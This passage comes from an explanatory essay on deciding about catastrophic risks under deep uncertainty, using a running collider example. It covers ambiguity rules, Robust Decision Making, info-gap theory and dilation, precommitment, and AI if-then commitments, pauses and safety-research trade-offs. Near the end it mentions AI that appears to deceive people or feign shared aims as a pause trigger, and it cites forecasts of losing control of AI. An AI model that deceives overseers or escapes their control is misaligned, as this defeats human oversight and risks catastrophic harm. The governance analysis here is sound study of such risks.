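| Worst-case expected value | Refuse | 1 in a million |
| Minimax regret | Refuse | 2 in a million |
| Mix with a quarter of the weight on the worst case | Refuse | 4 in a million |

Unlike these rules, the smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff and two colleagues published in 2005, uses probabilities inside the range. The decision-maker gives each probability a weight, and then counts expected losses more heavily than expected gains. Suppose she gives a weight of 95 per cent to one in a billion and 5 per cent to one in 100,000. The weighted average value of going ahead is about +0.50. If she counts expected losses three times as heavily, the value falls to −0.40 and she refuses. As her aversion to ambiguity grows without limit, the model approaches Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

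Aversion to ambiguity can favour the option that looks less cautious. In an analysis with Simon Dietz, Heal and Millner found that ambiguity aversion could either raise or lower the best level of cuts to greenhouse gas emissions. In simulations with a standard model of the climate and the economy, it raised the benefits of cutting emissions, sometimes dramatically.

Under a permissive rule, an option is acceptable unless another has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. In the running example, this rule allows both going ahead and refusing. That may be an accurate description of the evidence, but a regulator still has to choose one.

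Under all of these rules, part of the argument is about the edges of the range instead of the probability. Two advisers who put the top of the range at 0.9 in a million and 1.1 in a million would disagree about what to do under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, just as they would if these were their single estimates. The rule still helps, because they no longer have to agree about anything below the top.

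### Robust Decision Making

Policy analysts often have many possible plans and no simple table of outcomes. Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making for such cases. Analysts run a computer model thousands of times with different assumptions and record how each plan performs in each simulated future. They then search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails, revise the plan, and run the model again. They want a plan that does acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

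*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes an application from 2000, in which David Robalino and Lempert examined whether governments should subsidise energy-saving technology as well as taxing carbon. They simulated an economy of many different energy users whose choices affected one another, and compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. Some of the model's inputs were well established, such as the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide, but for others they had only a range. A search algorithm picked out 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the full set of possibilities. They then varied the five inputs that mattered most to the choice of policy, and measured each policy's regret in each scenario.

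They found that the combination could outperform the tax alone if energy users had differing preferences and either the new technologies became much more cost-effective as their use spread or users learned about them by adopting them. The combination did better when severe climate damage and these departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely. Officials could use this result without agreeing on a forecast, but they would still have to decide whether the conditions were plausible.

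In the running example, analysts using the same procedure would find that going ahead fails when the risk is above one in a million, and would look for a plan that avoids this failure. Suppose engineers can design a smaller experiment that gains only 0.5 but limits the loss to 10,000, with the same range of probabilities.

| Option | Expected value at 1 in a billion | Expected value at 1 in 100,000 | Largest regret |
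|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | +0.999 | −9 | 9.4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Smaller experiment | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.5 |

The smaller experiment is now the best choice under both Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and minimax regret, even though nobody has learned more about the probability.

### Hidden probabilities and acceptable results

Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that analysts can say a plan does well in "most" futures without bringing back the probabilities they meant to avoid. Analysts need some way of measuring sets of futures to say that one is larger than another. In the running example, going ahead beats refusing at every risk from one in a billion to one in a million. Those risks make up 10 per cent of the range if equal intervals of probability count equally, but 75 per cent if each factor of ten counts equally.

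By an argument of Savage's, if the measure expresses how likely each probability is to be the right one, anyone can average over it to get a single probability. The first measure gives an average risk of about five in a million, and the second gives about 1.09 in a million. Both are above break-even, so going ahead has a slightly negative expected value even under the second measure, where it is the better option in three quarters of the range.

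Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that no probability in the range may be the right one, because the evidence supports only the range as a whole. The measure would then not be a probability, and there would be no reason to average over it. But they point out that users of the method often call the probabilities unknown, which implies that a right one exists. The reply also fails when analysts count possible futures instead of probabilities, since exactly one of those futures will happen.

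They also ask why a plan should only have to be acceptable. Lempert and his colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon, who advised people searching through options one at a time to stop at the first that is good enough. This saves the effort of searching further, but it gives no reason to settle for less when all the options are already known. A loosely stated version of the rule would even let a government choose a climate policy when another had lower emissions and lower costs in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad would add a requirement to exclude such choices.

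They draw a better argument from voting theory, treating each probability in the range as a voter. Suppose 60 per cent favour a combined tax and subsidy, and 40 per cent favour a tax alone. If someone splits the combined policy into two versions with different subsidies, and its supporters divide equally, the tax wins with 40 per cent against 30 for each version. The result changes only because someone described the options differently. If each voter can instead approve every policy that meets a fixed standard, most supporters of one combined version will also approve the other, so the split does no harm.

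This argument supports a fixed standard of what is acceptable, whereas Lempert and his colleagues usually measure regret, which changes when someone adds or removes an option. They prefer regret because decision-makers want to choose strategies that will not look foolish later. For catastrophes the fixed standard seems better. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it and there was therefore no regret in the technical sense. Mogensen and Thorstad admit, however, that some other voting method might be better still. They also admit that Robust Decision Making is too new to have a record of long-term successes, so the case for it is mainly theoretical for now.

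### The dispute over info-gap theory

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule needs an upper limit to the range, and sometimes nobody can supply one. The Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for these cases. He explains in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* that the analyst starts from her best model and works out, for each option, how wrong the model could be before the outcome became unacceptable. She then prefers the option that tolerates the largest error.

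In the running example, her best estimate of the risk is one in a billion. If she requires an expected value of at least 0.5, going ahead meets the requirement as long as the risk is no more than one in two million, so her estimate can be too low by a factor of 500. Refusing never meets it. If she requires only that the expected value is not negative, going ahead meets the requirement even if her estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000, but refusing meets it however wrong the estimate is. She would therefore go ahead under the first requirement and refuse under the second. Ben-Haim accepts this kind of reversal and thinks the right choice should depend on what the decision-maker needs. For a catastrophic risk, the decision then depends heavily on a requirement that someone has to choose.

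The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has called info-gap theory "voodoo decision making". He objects that the theory starts from a single estimate and tests the area around it, although under severe uncertainty that estimate is likely to be badly wrong. He also argues that the theory is a form of worst-case analysis under another name. Ben-Haim replies that the test is local if an option tolerates only small errors, but not if it tolerates enormous ones. In that case, he argues, the analyst can be confident in the option even if the estimate is far off.

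Ben-Haim's answer works only if the analyst can tell whether an error is enormous. Even a factor of 1,000 may not be a generous margin, since NASA's managers and engineers disagreed by that much about the risk of the space shuttle. To know whether it is enough for a collider, she needs some idea of how wrong the estimate might be, and the theory is meant for people who have no such idea. Its calculation is still useful for showing critics how large an error they would have to find.

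### When evidence widens the range

Good's theorem does not protect someone who has a range of probabilities, because free evidence can make the range wider. Philosophers call this dilation.

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White gave an example that starts with a statement about which you know nothing, so your probability for it is anywhere between 0 and 1. A friend who knows whether it is true writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin. Before it lands, your probability for heads is exactly one half. If it lands with the statement facing up, it has landed heads only if the statement is true. Your probability for heads must now equal your probability for the statement, so it widens from one half to the whole range between 0 and 1. It would widen just as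 much if the denial landed facing up.

*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows how this can lead someone to pay to avoid evidence. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Of the twenty marbles, ten are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble will come from, and a bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. The chance of black is one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1. If the bettor learns which urn will be used, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected value anything from −1 to 3. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule she would then decline the bet and get 0. Since she can foresee this, she would pay any amount less than 1 not to be told.

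Something similar could happen in the running example. Suppose there are two machines, one perfectly safe and the other with a risk of 1.6 in a million, and nobody knows which is which. A fair coin has decided which one the laboratory receives, so the risk is 0.8 in a million and going ahead is worth +0.2. If the decision-maker reads the serial number, the risk could be anything from 0 to 1.6 in a million. The worst case is now −0.6, so she refuses, and by her own rule she would have done better not to look. A more realistic case is an operator who knows the average accident rate for many plants, then learns that her own plant has a rare design with no record.

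James Joyce, a philosopher who defends ranges, thinks dilation is reasonable because the evidence is more relevant than it looks. Someone nearly sure that White's statement was true would rightly treat the coin's landing as strong evidence for heads, while someone nearly sure that the statement was false would treat the same landing as strong evidence for tails. A person who cannot choose between these views ought to be unsure what the evidence means.

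Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that Joyce's defence fails. Under the Reflection Principle, people's present probabilities should match those they expect to have later. In White's example, you know that your range will run from 0 to 1 whichever side lands facing up, yet your probability now is one half. Topey concludes that supporters of ranges must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept a single probability in this case. Changing the mathematics may not help much, since Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, writes that a theory based on the prices people would pay for bets avoids several other puzzles about updating, but not dilation.

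Bradley and Steele accept dilation and change the decision rule. They prove that the permissive rule never requires anyone to avoid free evidence. Good's theorem implies that, for any probability in the range, learning is at least as good as not learning, provided that the later choice follows that probability. The permissive rule allows that choice after every result, so not learning can never be clearly better. The rule still allows someone to pay to avoid evidence. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for ranges can do better, since any rule that ranks every option and departs from expected value will sometimes require such payments.

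This seems a fair defence of ranges, but the permissive rule avoids requiring ignorance because it requires so little in general. In the running example, a regulator could not use it to decide whether to go ahead. Someone who needs a firm answer can use Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, but before commissioning a study she should check whether the study's results might only split a known average into unknown parts.

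### Narrowing the range or changing the plan

Most safety studies examine the danger itself and can settle a choice by lowering the top of the range. In the running example, if a second study that detects 99 per cent of flaws found none, the top of the range would fall from one in 100,000 to about one in ten million. The worst case for going ahead would then be about +0.9, so all the rules in the table would favour it without anyone needing to know where in the remaining range the true risk lies.

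If a study that detects only 10 per cent of flaws finds none, the worst case would still be about −8. If nobody knows which kind of study it is, a cautious reader has to use the lower figure.

A range can also be too wide for ordinary evidence to narrow. If the decision-maker starts with a range of 0 to 1 for the chance of a flaw, including both ends, the range will be the same after a clean result, because merely probable evidence cannot change a probability of exactly 0 or 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some supporters of ranges reply that nobody should start from complete ignorance. If the upper limit started at 90 per cent, the same clean result from the stronger study would lower it to about 8 per cent, but someone would have to justify the 90 per cent without using the study.

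When analysts can't lower the top of the probability range far enough, they can still look for a plan that is acceptable even at that probability. The smaller experiment has a positive expected value at any risk below about one in 20,000, which is 50 times the limit for the original experiment. Engineers could therefore make the choice acceptable by reducing the possible loss, even if physicists never agreed on the probability.

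## The case for committing in advance

A decision-maker may choose a good rule and then fail to apply it. By the time the choice comes, she may have spent years and a lot of money on the project. Advocates of precommitment argue that if her judgement will be worse or more biased by then, she should decide now which findings will stop the project and make that decision hard to reverse.

Suppose that in the running example she decides to refuse if the risk is above the break-even level of one in a million. The laboratory then builds the machine. Staff have moved house to work on it, ministers have promised results, and leaving it idle would mean admitting that the money was wasted. She now values the gain at 5 instead of 1, so her break-even probability rises to 5 / 1,000,005, or about five in a million. If a study then puts the risk at three in a million, going ahead has an expected value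 of about −2 on her original values and about +2 on her present ones. She would have refused on this evidence before construction, but now she would go ahead. More analysis of the danger would not correct this, because the change is in how she values the gain and not in her estimate of the risk.

### Ulysses and the Sirens

The usual example of committing in advance comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them, and that sailors who did so died. He had his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release.

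In *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), the social theorist Jon Elster explains that people may bind themselves to guard against passion, a change in their preferences, or time inconsistency, in which the plan that looks best now will predictably not look best later. They can remove an option, make it more expensive, delay access to it, or avoid learning about it. A laboratory could leave out a part that the machine needs, deposit money that it would lose if it broke its promise, or agree to wait a year after any request to restart. Ignorance is less useful here, because a decision-maker who avoids tempting information may also miss evidence of danger.

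Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, describes the traditional view that people commit themselves while calm to prevent decisions they would make in the heat of emotion. He also distinguishes strategic from non-strategic precommitment. Ulysses's commitment was non-strategic because he wanted to control only himself, and the Sirens would have sung the same song whether or not he was tied up. A strategic commitment is meant to change what other people do, so it can be worth making even for someone whose judgement will never falter.

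### Promises that a clear-headed regulator would break

In work for which they shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, Kydland and Prescott showed why a government can do better by committing in advance (*Rules Rather than Discretion*, 1977). Suppose a government does not want people to live on a flood plain but would protect any houses already there. If people were sure it would never build dams and levees, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will find it best to protect them. So they build there, and the government pays for the dams and levees.

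A simplified version of the proof is short. Let *x* be what people do first, *π* the policy that the government chooses afterwards, and *S*(*x*, *π*) the value of the result to society. A government that waits treats *x* as fixed, so it chooses the policy at which

∂*S*/∂*π* = 0.

But people choose *x* according to the policy they expect, so *x* depends on *π*. The best policy to announce and keep therefore satisfies

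∂*S*/∂*π* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*π*) = 0.

The additional term is the effect of later policy on earlier behaviour. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice at every date, given past events and that later governments will choose in the same way. A consistent policy is not the best one unless the additional term is zero. This problem arises even when each government considers the whole future. Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it also arises in a society of identical households, where interests don't conflict.

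The same thing can happen with a dangerous machine. Suppose building it costs 4, switching it on yields 5, and the risk is three in a million, which is an expected loss to society of 3. The company pays the 4 and receives the 5, while the public bears the risk.

| | Expected value to society | Profit to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 0 |
| Build and switch on | −2 | +1 |
| Build and leave off | −4 | −4 |

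The regulator would prefer that the company never build the machine. Once it exists, society loses 2 if it is switched on and 4 if it stays off, so she permits its use. The company foresees this and builds it. If she could commit in advance to refusing, the company would not build it, and society would lose nothing.

She makes no mistake at any stage, because once the company has spent the 4, the gain from switching on really is 5. A rise in her estimate of the gain from 1 to 5 can therefore reflect either bias or a real change. Commitment can help in both cases, but if the change is real, it helps only if the company believes her before it starts to build.

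### The parts of a workable commitment

A promise to stop "if the project looks too dangerous" would do little, because the decision-maker would judge the danger by her new standard. She needs an observable trigger whose meaning won't change after she has spent the money. For a collider, "the risk exceeds one in a million" is a poor trigger because nobody can observe the risk. "An outside physicist demonstrates an error that removes one of the report's limits" is better, although people can still argue about what counts as a demonstration.

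The commitment must also specify an action, such as keeping the machine off until a new report replaces the old one. Otherwise the trigger may lead only to a meeting. Someone without a stake in the project has to judge whether the trigger has occurred, just as Ulysses could rely on his crew because they could not hear the song.

The decision-maker must face a penalty for breaking the commitment. In the running example, a penalty of 4 for going ahead after the trigger would cancel the rise in the felt gain and bring her break-even probability back to about one in a million. With a penalty of only 1, she would still go ahead at any risk below about four in a million.

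Finally, the commitment needs a rule for revising it. *Ulysses Unbound* (2009), Elster's chapter on constitutions, quotes Spinoza's example of the Persian kings, who could not repeal a law once they had established it. The story Spinoza cites, from the Book of Daniel, also shows the danger of making laws irrevocable. King Darius signed a decree, discovered that it condemned his adviser Daniel to the lions, and could not withdraw it. A better rule would allow changes, but only after a delay and with the agreement of someone who does not gain from the project.

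### If-then commitments for AI

AI companies began to publish promises of this kind in late 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, calls them if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, a developer must have certain protections in place if an AI model has a certain capability, and will delay the model if necessary (Karnofsky, 2024).

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example of such a commitment. The trigger, called a tripwire capability, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer whose model had this capability could offer the model only in ways that reliably prevented determined users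 from getting such advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that could not meet these conditions would not deploy or even keep the model, and would probably have to pause development once tests showed that the tripwire was near.

People who disagree about whether or when dangerous models will arrive can accept the same commitment to add strong protections if tests find a dangerous capability. Someone who expects such models next year will expect to need the protections soon, while someone who thinks they will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than tests. Both must still agree that the protections would be worth their cost if the capability appeared.

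Nobody can run the experiment that would best show whether a model has crossed this tripwire, because volunteers would have to make and release a weapon. Researchers could instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but that is slow and expensive. When Karnofsky was writing, researchers more often tested models with chemistry and biology questions that were easier than the real task. A model that fails such a test is unlikely to help a weapon-maker much, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. A developer can therefore add a buffer by requiring the protections as soon as tests suggest the capability is close.

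By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed commitments of this kind, with almost no outside enforcement. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and thought the system would eventually need external auditors and regulation. He also suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause, which would free a developer if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. The clause keeps careful developers from falling behind careless ones, but it also releases them from their commitments when the competitive pressure to break them is strongest.

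### Pauses and moratoriums

When a trigger stops a project, people also need to know how it can start again. Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he prefers a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a pause (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026). A pause implies that development resumes automatically, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it.

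The choice between a one-year pause and a moratorium matters most when a committee cannot agree. If it is still divided after a year, the project restarts under the pause but stays stopped under the moratorium. A moratorium also gives sponsors a reason to pay for evidence of safety, whereas under a pause they need only wait. A moratorium seems the better default for a collider, because refusal is easy to reverse, but an automatic restart may be safer for research on a vaccine that people may need soon.

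Ord accepts that a moratorium could backfire. It might provoke a backlash, let computing power accumulate, or leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it ended. But it might also become normal, discourage speculative investment and grow easier to maintain. A commenter on *Deconfusing Pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought a moratorium of years or decades could be very valuable, but only if people eventually lifted it, because giving up the technology forever would waste most of humanity's potential.

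Ord does not yet know exactly what a moratorium should limit. One option he mentions is the yearly increase in AI capabilities.

### A speed limit that a regulator would keep

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study limits of this kind mathematically in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot later scale it back. A regulator can tax, subsidise or cap it. The technology is either good or bad, and the further the company scales it, the more society gains or loses. People can learn which it is by scaling it up, which may do irreversible harm, or by waiting, which postpones any benefits.

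The company knows at least as much as the regulator and cares relatively less about harm. If society's payoff is *v*, the company's is *g*(*v*), where *g* is increasing and convex and *g*(0) = 0. For instance, the company in the running example might gain 1 but lose only 10,000 through bankruptcy, while society would lose 1,000,000.

The regulator limits the company to the pace she would choose for scaling the technology if she controlled it directly and had only her own information. She adjusts the limit as evidence arrives, and neither taxes nor subsidises the company while it complies.

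Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule gives a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit across everything the company might know and every such preference it might have. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then she cannot do better than controlling the technology herself, so no rule can guarantee more than direct control would give. They also show that the speed limit always gives at least that much. A company stays below the cap only when it has learned something discouraging or wants to wait for news. Because the company is more willing than society to take risks, society also benefits when the company slows down. In the running example, the company would stop voluntarily only if it thought the risk was above about one in 10,000, a hundred times society's break-even probability.

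Their second theorem concerns commitment. They call a rule time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no switch to another rule would do at least as well in every case the regulator still considers possible and better in some. A rule can fail this test because the company changes its pace to influence later rules, or because the regulator has ruled out the cases that justified it. She may also lose her reason to carry out the plan once the technology has grown.

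If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee. Any other rule with that guarantee must impose the same cap, but it may also reward the company for moving closer to that cap. The regulator would later do better by removing the reward, because without it the company would stop sooner if it had bad news.

A regulator who uses this speed limit would not need to commit in advance, provided she values gains and losses the same way throughout. If money and publicity lead her to value the gain at 5, she will raise the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave out any large investment before scaling begins, so their theorem does not cover a company that builds first and relies on the regulator to give in.

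Deep uncertainty causes a more basic difficulty because the regulator starts with a probability that the technology is bad. The guarantee protects her if she doesn't know what the company knows and wants, but not if that probability is wrong. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that a technology is either good or bad at every scale, which excludes one that is useful when small and dangerous when large. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

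### Two promises that may conflict

Developing a technology slowly can also give researchers time to make it safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise about AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. The paper considers two promises, a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on delay, which is meant to keep a rival from taking the lead.

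Gan takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, developers need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. People have a 75 per cent chance of irreversibly losing control of AI during that time. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the regulator can allow 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months.

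Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge *S*, which multiplies the danger from every later model by e^(−*S*). Gan measures danger as a hazard rate, which can exceed 1. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, equivalent to about a 4.8 per cent chance of catastrophe in a month. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would create a hazard of 2.82, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers therefore need at least

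*S* = ln(2.82 / 0.0492) ≈ 4.05,

which is enough to halve the danger about 5.8 times. With all the developer's computing power devoted to safety, they would add about 0.236 a month at the productivity that Gan fits to the scenario. They would thus need at least 17.2 months of learning, well within the 30 available.

If research were only a fraction *a* as productive, they would need 17.2 / *a* months, which is more than 30 when *a* is below about 0.57. If a regulator cannot rule out productivity that low, she cannot guarantee both promises under any rule.

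Above that level, the developer still needs computing power to build the AI. Gan proposes spending the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then following the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in a year, so the developer can then follow the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Under this plan, the developer keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value.

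| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out (fitted value = 1) | Can she guarantee both promises? | Loss of five-year value to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, with a cheaper version of the plan | 4.1% |

At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario. Customers receive nothing until development ends in month 30. The plan's risk is much lower than the ceiling allows, because the hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A developer that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

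Gan acknowledges that these figures rest on judgements, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. Gan fitted the productivity of this research to the AI Futures Project's opinion that a system of risk assessments and limits, which Gan treats as equivalent to a 12-month pause, would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40 per cent. Other forecasters put the danger at full speed much lower, but that alone would not change the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69, because Gan would lower the ceiling in proportion.

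Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from early models fully protects later ones. If half that knowledge were lost, the plan would need higher productivity than the fitted value. Gan further assumes that developers obey the rules, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that the rival does not respond.

The arithmetic is still useful to someone drafting a commitment. If research might prove too unproductive for her to keep both promises, she should state in advance which one she would give up. Otherwise people will make that choice under pressure, when the rival is close.

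### Triggers that nobody can measure

To enforce Gan's ceiling, assessors would have to estimate the monthly chance of something that has never happened. A regulator could instead fix how much computing power a developer uses for customers, capability research and safety research. These shares are easier to check, although safety research can be hard to tell from capability research. But development would then keep to the same timetable even if safety research achieved little, so the danger would depend on how productive that research was. In Gan's scenario, one such rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. The regulator has to choose between a trigger that closely tracks the danger and one that she can observe.

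Tests of AI capabilities fall between the two. Karnofsky thinks testers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire capability. A model that fails a test might pass with different instructions, further training or extra tools, so testers have to work hard to get its best performance. A developer that hopes to continue has little reason to make that effort. The independent judge should therefore run the tests, or at least be able to repeat them, instead of only reading the developer's results.

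A poor trigger can also give false comfort. A promise to stop if a weak reviewer finds a flaw is still worth having, as long as nobody treats a clean review as permission to go ahead.

### Commitments that outlast their reasons

The person who makes a commitment usually has less evidence than the person who has to keep it. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who told them to tie him to the mast or the one who begs to be released. Ulysses had helped them somewhat by warning them that he would beg. A regulator who changes her mind may have given in to pressure or learned something.

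Suppose that the risk in the running example turns out to be *r* in a million, and that she now values the gain at 5 instead of 1. Let *q* be the probability that the change is a bias and not a discovery that the project is worth more. Refusing is worth 0, and going ahead has an expected value of about

*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)(5 − *r*) = 5 − 4*q* − *r*.

Keeping the commitment is better when *r* is above 5 − 4*q*. If bias and discovery are equally likely, she should keep it at risks above three in a million. If she is 90 per cent sure that she is biased, she should keep it at risks above 1.4 in a million. This favours a firm stop when the risk is well above the original break-even level and a slower review when it is closer. It is harder to allow exceptions to a commitment meant to deter a company from building, because the company would count on them.

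Understanding of AI may change faster than commitments do. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests and protections then in use could look ill-conceived a year or two later, and that the most important risks might be ones nobody had yet considered.

People have drawn opposite lessons from recent AI development. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines commitments people might have made in 2020, such as pausing development if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their aims. It argues that models have now met or nearly met all the conditions in such commitments, so companies should pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo think a 2023 open letter's call for a pause in giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal.

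Both descriptions could be accurate, since a warning sign can appear without the harm it was meant to predict. The trigger may have been badly chosen, or the danger may be real and still to come. It would be easier to tell which if the people who set the trigger also recorded why they chose it and what would change their minds. For a collider, they could record that new data on cosmic rays might justify revising the commitment, but that money already spent on the machine would not.

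## Whether waiting brings knowledge in time

Anyone who sets a trigger in advance expects to know more later, and the same expectation might lead her to postpone the dangerous step itself. Postponing helps only if useful knowledge arrives during the delay and she can still act on it afterwards. In the meantime, she forgoes whatever the project would have produced. People who favour more analysis or precaution tend to think the benefits of delay are large and the losses small, while their opponents often think the reverse.

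### The value of keeping a choice open

Someone who takes an irreversible step gives up the chance to respond to later news. Two papers published in 1974 showed that a simple sum of expected benefits leaves out this loss: *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, by Claude Henry.

Suppose a government can dam a valley now or in ten years, and nobody can restore the valley once it is flooded. A dam built now yields 1 over the first ten years. After ten years, people will know how much they value the wild valley. There is an even chance that the dam will be worth 6 more than the valley after that, and an even chance that it will be worth 4 less. Building now has an expected value of 1 + ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 2, so a government that compared it only with never building would build. But waiting,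 and then building only if the dam turns out to be worth more than the valley, has an expected value of ½ × 6 = 3.

Waiting is better here only because the dam is permanent and the news is useful. If engineers could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, building now would be worth 1 + 3 = 4. If ten years brought no news, waiting would be worth only 1, the dam's average later value. Arrow and Fisher called the value that waiting gains from news, here 3 − 1 = 2, a "quasi-option value".

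Write *b* for the benefit of building early and *X* for the later value of the dam compared with the valley. Building now is worth *b* + E[*X*], where E means the expected value, and waiting is worth E[max(*X*, 0)]. Waiting is therefore better when

E[max(−*X*, 0)] > *b*.

The left side includes only the cases in which the dam turns out to be a mistake. If the good outcome would still be available later, raising its value from 6 to 60 would add the same amount to both plans, so it would not change which is better. The economist Ben Bernanke named this the bad news principle in 1983.

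In the running example, suppose the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and a flaw brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Waiting a year reduces the gain by 5 per cent and reveals 90 per cent of flaws. If a flaw appears, the decision-maker refuses.

| Loss in a catastrophe | Value of going ahead now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | −0.001 | +0.85 |
| 100,000 | +0.90 | +0.94 |
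| 10,000 | +0.99 | +0.95 |

Waiting is clearly better in the top row and slightly better in the middle row. In the bottom row she should go ahead, because the loss from a year's delay is greater than the loss from the flaws it would reveal. The two plans are equally good when the loss is about 57,000.

Each further year of waiting adds less than the one before, as with successive studies. With a loss of 1,000,000, waiting two years would be worth about 0.89 if the second year revealed 90 per cent of the remaining flaws, and 0.80 if it revealed none.

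### When inaction is irreversible too

These calculations assume that nothing irreversible happens during the wait. But the project might protect people from another danger that could also cause a loss of 1,000,000, as vaccine research might protect them from a natural pandemic, and each year of waiting would leave them exposed to it. With the figures in the top row, going ahead at once is better than waiting a year if the yearly risk from the other danger is above about 0.85 in a million. The wish to keep options open is then a reason to go ahead sooner, because a pandemic would remove options.

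In climate policy, both acting and waiting close off options. Emissions are hard to reverse, and so is early spending on equipment that a government cannot easily sell if warming turns out to be mild. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's reasoning supports whichever course leaves open more of the choices people may later want, but someone has to work out which course that is.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

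Delaying a project for a year reveals its flaws only if people can learn about them without running it. For colliders they sometimes can, since astronomers can study white dwarfs while the machine is off. In other cases people learn about a technology mainly by using it.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assumed the first kind of learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a technology such as generative AI raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be dangerous. People learn about the danger over time, regardless of how much they use the technology. If a disaster happens, some sectors that adopted it may be unable to switch back to their old technology. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster, because each year without a disaster makes it look safer. If the damage would be proportional to the productivity gains, a faster-growing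 technology should be adopted more slowly. Companies that do not bear all the damage adopt it too quickly, and a single rule for every sector generally cannot fully correct this.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2024) instead considers what happens if people discover harms only through real use. People then learn nothing by waiting, and they get the benefits later. Faster adoption usually makes sense under this assumption, because it reveals harms sooner and lets regulators respond. The case for it is stronger if people can withdraw the technology afterwards.

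Suppose a one-year trial of a harmful technology in one town has a 2 per cent chance of causing a visible accident that exposes the harm. Running the trial in 50 towns raises that chance to 64 per cent. The wider trial may well be worth it if each accident is small and the towns can stop using the technology. But if a single accident could destroy all the towns, the wider trial would only make the disaster likely to happen sooner.

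The two models lead to opposite recommendations for different kinds of harm. Gans's reasoning suits frequent, repairable harms, such as errors in an AI system that sorts job applications. It works poorly for rare catastrophes because even a thousand safe runs provide almost no evidence about a one-in-a-million risk, though waiting may not reveal such a risk either.

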